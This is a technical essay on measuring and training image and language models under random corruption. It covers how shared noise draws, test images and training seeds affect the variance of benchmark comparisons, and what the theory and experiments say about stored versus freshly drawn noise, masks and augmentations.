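Researchers who run simulations have long used *common random numbers*. To compare two ways of staffing a call centre, for example, they simulate both with the same customers calling at the same times. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains that the aim is to attribute any difference in performance to the systems rather than to random fluctuations in the conditions. Comparing two models on the same stored noise has the same benefit.

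Let $q_i$ be the second model's chance of missing image $i$, and let $c_i$ be the covariance between the two models' mistakes on that image over shared draws, which is the chance that both miss it on the same draw minus $p_i q_i$. If $A$ and $B$ are the measured errors,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i - q_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[c_i]}{nR}$$

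If each model gets its own draws, $c_i$ is zero and the last term disappears. Using the same images for both models still reduces the first term. Miller's formula for paired comparisons assumes that $c_i$ is zero, which is reasonable because two language models sample their answers independently.

Suppose both models always get the same 5,000 of the 10,000 images right and always miss the same 3,000. The other 2,000 are borderline. On one shared draw of corruptions, both models miss 800 of the borderline images, only the first misses another 200, and only the second misses another 140. Their error rates are 40.0% and 39.4%, so the second model leads by 0.6 points, and they disagree on 340 images. With separate draws, they would miss the same borderline image only by coincidence, and they would disagree on about 1,000. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the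 number of disagreements, divided by the number of images.

| Test design | Standard error of the difference (points) | Size of the 0.6-point lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Different images, separate draws | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Same images, separate draws | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Same images, same draws | 0.18 | 3.3 |

Only the last design would show convincingly that the second model is better, by the usual threshold of about two standard errors. A researcher using separate draws would have to test each model on about three draws per image to match that design.

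This case is especially favorable to shared draws, because the models agree about every image that isn't borderline. If each model instead always missed 500 images that the other always got right, with the error rates unchanged, the standard error would be 0.37 points with shared draws and 0.45 with separate ones. Both are too large to show which model is better.

The same contrast determines whether extra draws are worthwhile. In the first case, five shared draws per image would cut the standard error of the difference from 0.18 to 0.08 points, although they would hardly make either model's own score more precise. In the second case, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 0.37 to 0.33. So repetition helps most when two models can handle the same images and differ mainly in how often the random draw changes the result on borderline ones.

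Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests that when two language models are compared, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random answers. This may not hold for image classifiers under noise, because their answers add no randomness of their own and stored corruptions already give them a common source of randomness.

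The benefit of common random numbers also varies widely between simulations. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that, in a model of deaths in childbirth, the technique reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 38 in one comparison and 3 in another. But it reduced the variance by only 10.2% in a simulation of airport runways, according to *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025). It can also fail to reduce the variance at all, as *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) notes. For classifiers, that would happen if the draws that hurt one model tended to help the other, which seems unlikely for ordinary noise.

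The models also have to actually receive the same draws. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes how using a single random-number generator can prevent this in disease simulations. An extra infection in one run uses up random numbers, so everything after it gets different numbers from those in the matching run. Something similar could happen when corruptions are generated in memory if one model's code used random numbers between images, but not when the models are tested on the same stored files.

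### The cost of a fixed draw

When studies use the same stored draw, averaging their results does not reduce the error from that draw. In the 40% example, the draw typically moves the model's score by 0.22 points. If 20 laboratories each tested that network on the same photographs with their own noise, the draws would typically move the average of their scores by only 0.05 points. If all 20 used the same stored files, they would get the same score, and the draw would still typically move their average by 0.22 points.

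Testing two models on the same corrupted files removes only the effects of the random draw that are equal for both. The draw can still favour one model, and every paper that compares the two on those files will include that advantage. A replication using the same files would reproduce it exactly, which might look like confirmation.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make a related objection to fixed test sets in general. They accept the case for comparing methods on the same examples, but argue that researchers want to know how methods perform on the distribution the examples came from, and one finite set gives limited information about that. They recommend repeatedly resampling the data into training and test sets so that comparisons can detect smaller improvements.

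The random draw has little effect on an ImageNet-C score. The variance it adds to the result on one image is at most 0.25, so with 50,000 photographs the standard error from the draw is at most 0.22 points for any one corruption family and severity. In a plain average over all 75 conditions, it is at most about 0.03 points, as long as the draws are independent across conditions. The uncertainty from the choice of photographs shrinks much less in that average, because the same photographs appear in every condition.

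Some newer benchmarks may lose part of this averaging. Saxena and colleagues compute each sample's seed from its number in the dataset and one fixed base seed. If the seed depends on nothing else, an image gets the same random numbers at every severity, so specks that cover the dog's face at one severity cover it at all of them, only more faintly at the lower ones. They test on a random 20% of the data, selected with a second fixed seed, so every run also uses the same images.

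### Test images, corruption draws and training seeds

Comparing training methods instead of finished networks adds a third source of variation, the training seed. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the same method produces a different network with each seed. The seed affects the answers to all the test images together, so adding images doesn't average out its effect as it does with noise drawn separately for each image.

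Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, language and the binding of small proteins. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial parameters or the order of the examples generally caused less than half as much. In the classification tasks, the variation from resampling was close to what the limited number of test examples alone would produce. The combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best method.

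Those results concern ordinary test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 training seeds for ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs, with 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds. Differences between seeds can be larger on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trains a smaller network, ResNet-18, for corruption robustness with eight seeds. The standard deviations below are calculated from its individual results.

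| Test | Baseline accuracy (%) | Lowest of eight seeds (%) | Highest of eight seeds (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 69.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet-C | 32.9 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 1.00 |
| ImageNetV2-C | 24.4 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 0.93 |

Results vary across seeds about seven times as much on ImageNet-C as on clean images. One unusually good seed accounts for much of this, but the standard deviation is still 0.5 points without it. The paper describes the variance as minimal. Every seed does beat the baseline, but the improvement ranges from 1.3 points with the worst seed to 4.7 with the best.

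The corruption draw can't explain these differences. If the study used the full stored benchmark, all eight networks were tested on the same draws. Even with different draws, an average over the whole benchmark could change by only a few hundredths of a point. The third row shows that the networks also rank in the same order, apart from one tie, on a corrupted version of ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of photographs, as they do on ImageNet-C. So some of these networks seem to be more robust than others, even though they were trained with the same method.

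Clean accuracy may behave differently. *On the Extreme Variance* also cites Jordan (2023), who found that seeds that scored higher on one test set did no better on average on a second. Much of their apparent advantage was probably luck with the particular test images.

### Evaluations that repeat the corruption

Direct measurements of how the draw affects accuracy are scarcer. *OccStress* regenerated its corruptions five times in an audit, which at least shows that the scope for such an effect depends on the corruption family. Two versions of its "hole" corruption shared 87% of their altered cells, because the holes have to fit inside objects, compared with 31% for "semantic replacement". Testing on a new draw of the "hole" corruption would probably reveal little, since it is nearly the same test.

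In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) repeat an ImageNet-C evaluation over five seeds. They look for a direction in a network's internal representation that marks an image as corrupted, remove that direction, and check whether the network's accuracy recovers, which is different from measuring robustness. For shot noise and glass blur on one network, the score for detecting the corruption had an uncertainty (two standard errors over the seeds) of 0.00 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty was larger for some measurements of *steering disparity*, the share of the lost accuracy that removing the direction fails to restore, ranging from 0.00 to 0.16 depending on the method and the corruption.

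The second measure is a ratio, which may be why it varies more. If corruption lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points, an error of 2 points in the measured accuracy after the repair changes the disparity by 0.1. The test set is also small, apparently about 500 images from ten classes. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't say that the seeds change only the corruption draw. They also sample the images used to find each direction, so the figures can't be used to estimate the effect of the draw alone.

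It is often unclear what an error bar over several seeds measures. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests medical image classifiers under five corruptions at three severities, and gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds as a basic indication of variability. Its remark that the rankings do not seem to depend on a single split suggests that the seeds may change the data split. The standard deviation could reflect variation in the corruption draw, the data split, the training run or all three.

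Even when the seeds change only the draw, the spread in their scores doesn't include variation from the choice of images. In the 40% example, the spread would be about 0.22 points, less than half of the full standard error. On a static test it is zero, because a deterministic classifier gets the same score on the same files every time. Wang gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions. If one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, the second isn't reliably better, even if both models always give the same answers.

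Five total scores also give only a rough estimate of the draw's effect. A more precise method is to compute the variance across draws for each image, average those variances, and divide by the number of images. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The per-image method works for noise drawn independently for each image, but it would be wrong for training seeds, which affect all the images together.

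### When one stored draw is enough

A laboratory can estimate how much the draw matters by running its test twice with different noise and measuring the proportion of images on which the model's result changes between right and wrong. Half that proportion estimates $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. In the 40% example, about 10% of the results would change, which gives the correct value of 0.05. If only 1% changed, the standard error from the draw would be about 0.07 percentage points on 10,000 images, and further draws would not be worth running.

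One stored draw is enough for most comparisons on a benchmark the size of ImageNet-C, especially if the models are more than a few tenths of a point apart. It is not enough when researchers break the results down by class, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of each. With the same mix of easy, hard and borderline images as in the example, the draw alone would give one class's error rate a standard error of 3.2 points in a single condition. Averaging over several draws would remove most of that, but the choice of photographs would still contribute 6.2 points.

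Repetition is also useful for small test sets, particularly if nobody can collect more images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* rotates through the corruption families, so whether a difficult photograph gets snow or a mild change of brightness also depends on luck. Applying all 12 families to each of 1,000 photographs would remove that luck and take 12,000 evaluations per model, about a quarter of the number in one ImageNet-C condition.

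Several draws are also necessary when a single draw affects the whole test. If a program adds the same array of noise to every photograph, or puts the same misspelt instruction before every question, the draw's effect on the score no longer shrinks as $n$ grows, because even a million photographs would test only one noise pattern. A worst-case score over several perturbed sets of prompts also requires more than one draw by definition.

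To test a claim about a training method, the best first step is usually to train with more seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, as in *Suppress and Diversify*, the average score of five trained networks has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Testing only one network on five sets of noise would still leave an uncertainty of 1 point from the training seed.

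## Why fresh corruptions change what a network learns

A network can learn stored noise along with the pictures during training, but not during a test, because its training is already over. Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out exactly how a model learns the noise.

### Linear regression with noisy inputs

A linear model multiplies each of an input's $d$ numbers by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $w \cdot x$. Suppose we store $K$ noisy copies of each of $n$ inputs, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number (without clipping), and train on the squared error. The loss is

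$$L_K(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\big(y_i - w\cdot(x_i + \varepsilon_{ir})\big)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the noise in copy $r$ of input $i$. Let $e_i = y_i - w\cdot x_i$ be the model's error on the clean input, and let $\bar\varepsilon_i$ be the average of that input's $K$ stored noise vectors. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L_K(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[e_i^2 - 2e_i\,(w\cdot\bar\varepsilon_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}(w\cdot\varepsilon_{ir})^2\Big]$$

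Training with fresh draws minimises the limit of this loss as $K$ grows. The average noise shrinks to zero and takes the middle term with it, while the last term settles at its expected value:

$$L_\infty(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 + \sigma^2|w|^2$$

Fresh Gaussian noise changes the loss exactly as a penalty of $\sigma^2|w|^2$ on the size of the weights would. Statisticians call this ridge regression. The penalty makes sense because large weights amplify noise in the input.

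With a finite $K$, the middle term remains. For one input and a given set of weights, its typical size is $2|e_i|\sigma|w|/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. If the weights didn't depend on the noise, this term would be positive for some inputs and negative for others, and most of it would cancel. But training picks the weights after the noise is drawn, so it can lower the loss by making $w\cdot\bar\varepsilon_i$ agree in sign with $e_i$. The stored noise then offsets the model's error on the clean input. The more weights a model has, the more inputs it can do this for. With $K = 1$ and at least as many weights as inputs, it can normally fit every stored input exactly, whether or not it has learned anything about the clean ones.

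An extreme example is a set of 2,000 blank photographs, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$, and a model with 20,000 weights. There is nothing to learn, so the best policy is to answer 0 every time, which gives a loss of 1. The table gives the expected losses if gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and runs until the loss stops falling.

| Noisy copies per photograph | Stored inputs | Training loss | Loss on new noise |
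|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Fresh draws (the limit) | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one copy, the model fits every label perfectly by recognising the noise. With five copies, its loss on new noise is higher. The model still has enough weights to fit all 10,000 stored inputs, but the weights must be larger, which amplifies any new noise. Near ten copies, where there are as many stored inputs as weights, the loss on new noise becomes enormous. It approaches 1 only when the stored inputs far outnumber the weights.

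Researchers have found the same peak in less artificial settings. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, stored several noisy copies of each input and trained only the second layer of a two-layer network. The error on new data peaked when the number of trainable weights per original input equalled the number of copies, the point where the network can only just fit them all. With many copies, the noise again acted as a penalty on the weights, though a more complicated one, and in one simulation 180 copies nearly matched the limit. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds the peak in the same place for augmentations computed in advance, and reports that it disappears when training averages over all possible augmentations.

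The number of original inputs also matters. In the blank example, the result depends only on the total number of stored inputs, so one copy each of 200,000 photographs would work as well as 100 copies each of 2,000. With real photographs, the extra pictures would also add new content. A single stored copy may therefore be enough when the dataset is very large compared with what the network can memorise, and fresh draws should help most when the dataset is small.

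A network that trains for 90 epochs on fresh noise receives only 90 draws per photograph, but this differs from storing 90 noisy copies and training on them until the loss stops falling. The network uses each fresh draw for a single update, and its parameters at that moment can't depend on that draw. However, fresh draws make the path to the solution noisier. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) noted in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise needs many more presentations of the data to average the noise out.

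### Bishop's result for neural networks

A neural network's output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, so the penalty is no longer exactly $\sigma^2|w|^2$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty that replaces it when the noise is weak. His analysis assumes a dynamic protocol, in which each input gets a new noise vector every time it is used.

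Bishop first approximates the network's output on a noisy input by its output on the clean input plus corrections for the slope and curvature there. Averaging the squared error over the noise removes the terms with a single factor of noise, because the noise is zero on average. This leaves two corrections proportional to $\sigma^2$. One is the squared slope of the output with respect to each input, and the other is the curvature multiplied by the network's error.

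The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative, so a program that minimised it directly might push the loss down without limit. Bishop's main contribution was to show that it can be dropped. At the best solution, the network's output is already within about $\sigma^2$ of the average correct answer for each input, so the curvature term contributes only about $\sigma^4$. For a network $h$ with one output, this leaves

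$$L(h) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - h(x_i))^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\nabla h(x_i)|^2$$

where $\nabla h$ is the list of slopes. Penalties on a function's derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisation. They favour networks whose output changes little when a pixel changes slightly. For a linear model the slopes are simply the weights, and the formula gives back the ridge penalty.

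The approximation requires weak noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the average correct answer, so it is doubtful for the stronger corruptions in benchmarks. The most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is far from weak, and clipping gives the noise in very dark or very bright pixels a nonzero average. Bishop's result explains why training with noise tends to make a network smoother, but at that strength it probably can't predict how much smoother.

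### Infinitely many copies without drawing any

Bishop noted that one could minimise the penalised loss directly instead of adding noise. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, developed a version of this idea for linear models that also works with strong noise. Their method, *marginalised corruption*, replaces the average loss over stored corrupted copies with a formula for the expected loss, as if there were infinitely many copies.

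With squared error, the formula depends only on the mean and variance of each corrupted feature. If the corruption leaves the mean unchanged and affects each feature independently, it adds the penalty $\sum_j v_j w_j^2$, where $v_j$ is the average variance it gives feature $j$. For Gaussian noise, $v_j = \sigma^2$ for every feature. *Blankout* noise sets each feature to zero with probability $q$ and scales up the rest to keep the mean the same. Then $v_j$ is $q/(1-q)$ times the average of $x_j^2$, so features with large values, such as the counts of common words, get a stronger penalty. Training on $K$ explicit copies takes about $K$ times as long as ordinary training, but using the formula for squared error adds almost no time.

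They compared this limit with explicit copies on Amazon book reviews, using a linear model to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The model used counts of the 20,000 most common words, and they trained it on about 2,000 reviews and tested it on about 4,000. The error tended to fall as they increased the number of blankout copies from 1 to 256, and was lowest in the infinite limit. All the error rates they plot lie between 13% and 19%, so the improvement was at most 6 percentage points. In a longer version of the paper, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), they found the same trend for Poisson corruption, which replaces each word count with a random count that has the same average.

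The paper reports no peak near ten copies, though one might be expected because this problem has the same numbers of inputs and weights as the blank photographs. The reason is probably that the experiments also used an ordinary weight penalty with a tuned strength.

The book reviews in the test were clean, so that experiment measured generalisation, not robustness. To test robustness, van der Maaten and colleagues randomly deleted pixels from pictures of handwritten digits. With half the pixels gone, marginalised corruption improved on ordinary training by 40%, 47% or 60%, depending on the loss function. But they had tuned the models separately for each deletion rate, so this was not a held-out corruption. They also compared against models trained on clean data, which doesn't show how well a few stored corrupted copies would have done.

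Deep networks generally have no such exact formula, so the practical substitute is to draw fresh noise at each step. Approximate formulas exist for some networks. In *Marginalized Denoising Auto-encoders for Nonlinear Representations*, Chen, Weinberger and colleagues (2014) derived one for networks that learn to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data. Training with this approximation matched or beat training with explicit corruption, and took far fewer passes through the data.

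### Invariance as an average over draws

For squared error, there is also an exact result that holds for any network and any strength of corruption. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the network's average output over all draws of the corruption on input $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[(y - h(c(x;f,s,\omega)))^2\big] = (y - \bar h(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big[h(c(x;f,s,\omega))\big]$$

The first term is small when the average answer is right, and the second is small when the answer depends little on the draw. The second term is zero when the network is invariant to the corruption, so training on fresh draws directly rewards invariance. In the linear example, the second term is $\sigma^2|w|^2$.

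With $K$ stored copies, the second term is the variance over those copies only, so a network can make it zero and still give different answers on new draws. With $K = 1$, the term is always zero because a single answer has no variance. The loss for one photograph then doesn't reward giving the same answer under different noise. The network may still become more robust, since other photographs of dogs carry other noise and learning a detail of one noise pattern won't help with them. But this effect is indirect and depends on having plenty of similar photographs.

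Augmentation appears to do more than teach a network invariance. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary network trained on random horizontal flips with three kinds of network designed to be unaffected by such flips. The ordinary network did better on small and medium datasets, but the other three caught up as the dataset grew. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra randomness during training, which was lower with a fixed set of views than with fresh ones.

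Invariance is also the wrong goal if the corruption changes the correct label or, as van der Maaten and colleagues put it, the probabilities of the labels. Deleting a few words from an article rarely changes its topic. But if fog hides a dog completely, the network learns to label a grey rectangle "dog". Sampling more fog doesn't help, because it only brings the training loss closer to its average over all possible fog, which includes the cases where the dog is hidden.

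Reed and colleagues describe added noise as blurring the correct answers. For each noisy input, the network learns an average of the answers for the clean inputs that could have produced it. This does no harm if all those inputs have the same label, but it can move the boundary between two classes that lie close together. On the Amazon reviews, blankout worked best at rates of about 0.8 to 0.9, and the error rose sharply above 0.9, presumably because too few words were left to judge a review by. On a DNA sequence task, blankout removed about 15% of the errors, while swapping letters at random gave no improvement.

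When the correct answer is invariant, the gain can be large. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives an exact result for linear regression with more examples than weights and no weight penalty. With 100 examples and 50 weights, the expected error from estimating the weights is 1.02 times the variance of the label noise. If invariance leaves only 10 independent directions to estimate, the error falls to 0.11 times that variance.

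That guarantee doesn't hold for every model. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that augmentation can be harmful in ridge regression, even with a single input feature. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) finds that the gains come mainly from lower variance in the fitted model, but practitioners can't yet use its formulas to predict whether a particular augmentation will help.

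### Redrawing the mask

Masked pretraining needs a separate theory because a new mask changes what the network has to predict. Medina Moreira and colleagues developed one in October 2026. Their data resemble readings from many thermometers in one building. Every reading contains a trace of a shared signal, the weather outside, plus its own random noise, and some thermometers are much noisier than others. A network with a single hidden unit learns to predict a randomly masked fraction $r$ of the readings from the rest. It succeeds if its weights align with the pattern of the thermometers' responses to the weather.

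Hiding readings helps because the noise in one thermometer can't be predicted from the others, so only the shared signal is useful. A network that could see every reading might do better by simply copying the noisiest thermometers, since they account for most of the variation. This benefit comes from the prediction task itself. The number of masks has a separate effect, on how many samples the network needs before it starts to pick up the signal. When the signal is weak, that number is approximately

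$$n \approx d\,\frac{\kappa_2}{\beta^2}\left[1 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2r(1-r)} - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of thermometers, $\beta$ is the strength of the signal, and $\kappa_2$ measures how unevenly the noise is spread (it equals 1 when all the thermometers are equally noisy). Only the bracketed expression depends on the masks. The table gives its value for three masking ratios.

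| Fraction hidden, $r$ | One stored mask | Ten stored masks | Fresh masks (the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.75, common for images | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.15, as in BERT | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Storing a single mask per sample doubles the number of samples needed when half the readings are hidden, and nearly quadruples it when 15% are hidden. Storing ten masks per sample removes nine tenths of that increase in both cases, so BERT's ten copies would already have provided most of the benefit of fresh masks if the law applied to it.

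Counting pairs of thermometers explains the bracket. The network learns about a pair from a mask only if the mask splits it, hiding one thermometer and leaving the other visible, which has probability $p = 2r(1-r)$. With one stored mask, the network can therefore use only a fraction $p$ of the pairs in each sample, and it needs $1/p$ times as many samples as it would if it could use them all. With more masks, it uses more of the pairs and uses them more evenly. If each pair is weighted by the share of the $K$ masks that split it, the standard formula for unequal weights gives the bracket, $1 + (1-p)/(Kp)$. The extra masks let the network use more of the information already in the samples, but they add no information about the signal.

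The law is about recovering a hidden feature by masked prediction, so we can't use it to estimate a classifier's accuracy on noisy or foggy photographs. Medina Moreira and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but its predictions agree well with their simulations. In their experiments on larger image and language networks, more masks also generally worked better. The formula is different for networks that use ReLU, a very common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. At $r = 0.5$, the ReLU formula gives 4.0 for one mask, 1.9 for ten and 1.7 for fresh masks.

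With a stronger signal, fresh masks can have a further advantage. Medina Moreira and colleagues compared three sets of thermometers with the same average noise and the same $\kappa_2$ but different distributions of noise, and hid 95% of the readings. With one stored mask, the network needed 2.28 samples per thermometer in all three cases. With fresh masks, it needed 0.52, 0.44 and 0.55, because it could rely more on the cleaner thermometers as soon as it began to detect the signal. Even at the best possible masking ratio, the network would need 1.29 samples per thermometer with a single stored mask.

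## Experiments that compare fixed and fresh corruptions in training

If the theory holds for real networks, training on one stored draw per input should be clearly worse than training on fresh draws, and training on ten stored draws per input should be nearly as good. Masked pretraining is a convenient way to test this because researchers can store or redraw the masks without changing the rest of the training.

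### Masked language models

*RoBERTa* compared training a BERT network of 110 million parameters on BERT's ten stored masks per text with training it on fresh masks. The scores below are medians over five random seeds.

| Masking | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published BERT (ten stored masks) | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Ten stored masks, rerun | 78.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Fresh masks | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 |

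Fresh masks gained 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and lost 0.3 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The rerun of the static recipe beat the published BERT by 2 points on SQuAD 2.0, so rerunning the same recipe changed that score more than the masking did. *RoBERTa* adopted fresh masks anyway, partly for efficiency, and argues that they become crucial in longer training. That is plausible, since a network trained for 400 epochs on ten masks would use each one 40 times instead of four, but this comparison didn't test it.

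Medina Moreira and colleagues ran the missing condition, K = 1, in 2026. They trained BERT-Medium (about 51.5 million parameters) on 3.76 million text sequences of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 15% of the tokens hidden. Each network went through the text 109 times, so for each sequence it trained on the same mask 109 times with K = 1, on each of 10 masks about 11 times with K = 10, and on 109 separately drawn masks under the dynamic protocol. The text, architecture and number of updates were the same in all three conditions.

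They then fine-tuned the networks (trained them further on specific tasks) and tested them on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Each score is the average of three pretraining runs with two fine-tuning runs each.

| Task | One stored mask | Ten stored masks | Fresh masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.9 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.6 | 84.4 | 85.5 |
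| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 85.9 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 87.6 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 79.8 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 46.3 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 37.2 | 43.3 | 47.2 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with little training data) | 9.4 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Average | 62.7 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

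Going from one mask to ten raised the average by 3.1 points, and going from ten to fresh masks added another 0.6, so ten masks gave about 84% of the full gain. That is fairly close to the mask-resampling law's prediction that ten masks remove 90% of the extra samples a network needs. However, the law isn't about test scores, and the match may be partly luck.

The improvement from one mask to ten is unlikely to be due to chance, since on MNLI it is 3.4 points and the standard deviation between pretraining runs is 0.3 to 0.4. The further gain from fresh masks is less certain, because on MNLI it is only about twice its standard error, and on RTE fresh masks did worst. But all three RTE scores are close to zero, which is chance level on that task's measure, and they vary by 2 to 4 points between runs. Without RTE, the average gain from ten masks to fresh ones is 1.2 points instead of 0.6. Medina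 Moreira and colleagues also chose the fine-tuning learning rate for RTE, MRPC and CoLA using a network trained with ten masks, which may have favoured that condition slightly.

The 2019 result was correct but incomplete. Fresh masks are only slightly better than ten stored masks, but ten stored masks are much better than one.

### Masked images, and what cropping hides

The gap can be far larger for images. Medina Moreira and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that treats a picture as a grid of patches, to fill in the hidden patches of about 127,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. After 100 epochs they froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its outputs. The accuracy of this classifier, called a *linear probe*, measures how useful the network's internal representation is. With three quarters of the patches hidden, and one network per condition,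 they got these results:

| Pretraining masks | Correct class ranked first (%) | Correct class in the top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stored mask per image | 25.3 | 51.2 |
| Fresh masks | 40.0 | 68.8 |

For comparison, a network trained to reproduce whole photographs, with nothing hidden, reached at most 39.0% on the top-five measure. Hiding patches therefore added about 12 points, and redrawing the hidden patches added about 18 more.

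These networks trained without random cropping and flipping, which most image pipelines use. When Medina Moreira and colleagues added both back, the network with stored masks improved a lot and much of the gap closed. A stored mask always hides the same positions, such as the top left corner, but that corner may contain a dog's ear in one crop and a piece of sky in the next, so the network has to predict something new. A researcher who compared stored and fresh masks in an ordinary pipeline could easily conclude that redrawing masks hardly matters, when random cropping was already providing much of the same variation. Conversely, at suitable masking ratios, fresh masks gave about the same accuracy with or without cropping and flipping.

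They found a similar pattern with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, though there fresh masks kept some of their advantage at high masking ratios even with cropping. When they varied K from 1 to 32 on that network, accuracy generally rose towards the level of fresh masks. However, K also changed the learning-rate schedule, because the program adjusted the learning rate after each epoch and an epoch covered all the stored image-mask pairs. They therefore repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and compared the networks after 125,000 updates each, and accuracy still rose with K. The training error of the networks with stored masks also kept falling after their error on held-out images had levelled off or begun to rise, which is a sign of overfitting.

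It is unclear how long the 18-point gap would last with more training, because Medina Moreira and colleagues ran the longer schedules only with fresh masks. The 100-epoch schedule is short, and with more training and a longer-trained probe, fresh masks scored 61.5% on the stricter measure, up from 40.0%.

### How much data a stored copy is worth

For classifiers, Geiping and colleagues measured the value of fixed and fresh augmentation in units of extra training images. They first trained networks without augmentation on datasets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the accuracies, $f_{\text{ref}}(x) = a'x^{-c'} + b'$, where $x$ is the number of images. They fitted a similar curve, $f_{\text{aug}}$, to networks trained with augmentation. The number of extra images that the augmentation is worth is then

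$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(f_{\text{aug}}(x)) - x$$

For example, a network trained on 48,000 images with random crops was as accurate as one trained on about 124,000 images without augmentation. The crops had the same effect as adding about 76,000 images. The ratio of the larger number of images to the smaller is the *exchange rate*, here 2.59. A rate below 1 means that the augmentation lowered accuracy.

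The experiment used ResNet-18 networks and images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Every network trained for 60,000 updates, or 160 passes through 48,000 images. The stored copies replaced the original images, so a network with one copy per image trained on that copy 160 times, while a network with 32 copies per image trained on each about five times. The table gives the exchange rates for accuracy on new, unaltered CINIC-10 images.

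| Augmentation | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | 32 copies | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Random crops | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 2.54 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Flips and crops | 0.99 | 1.93 | 2.94 | 3.72 | about 4 | 3.79 |
| RandAug | 0.88 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| TrivialAug | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.12 |
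| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

(RandAug and TrivialAug apply randomly chosen changes, such as rotations and shifts in colour or contrast.)

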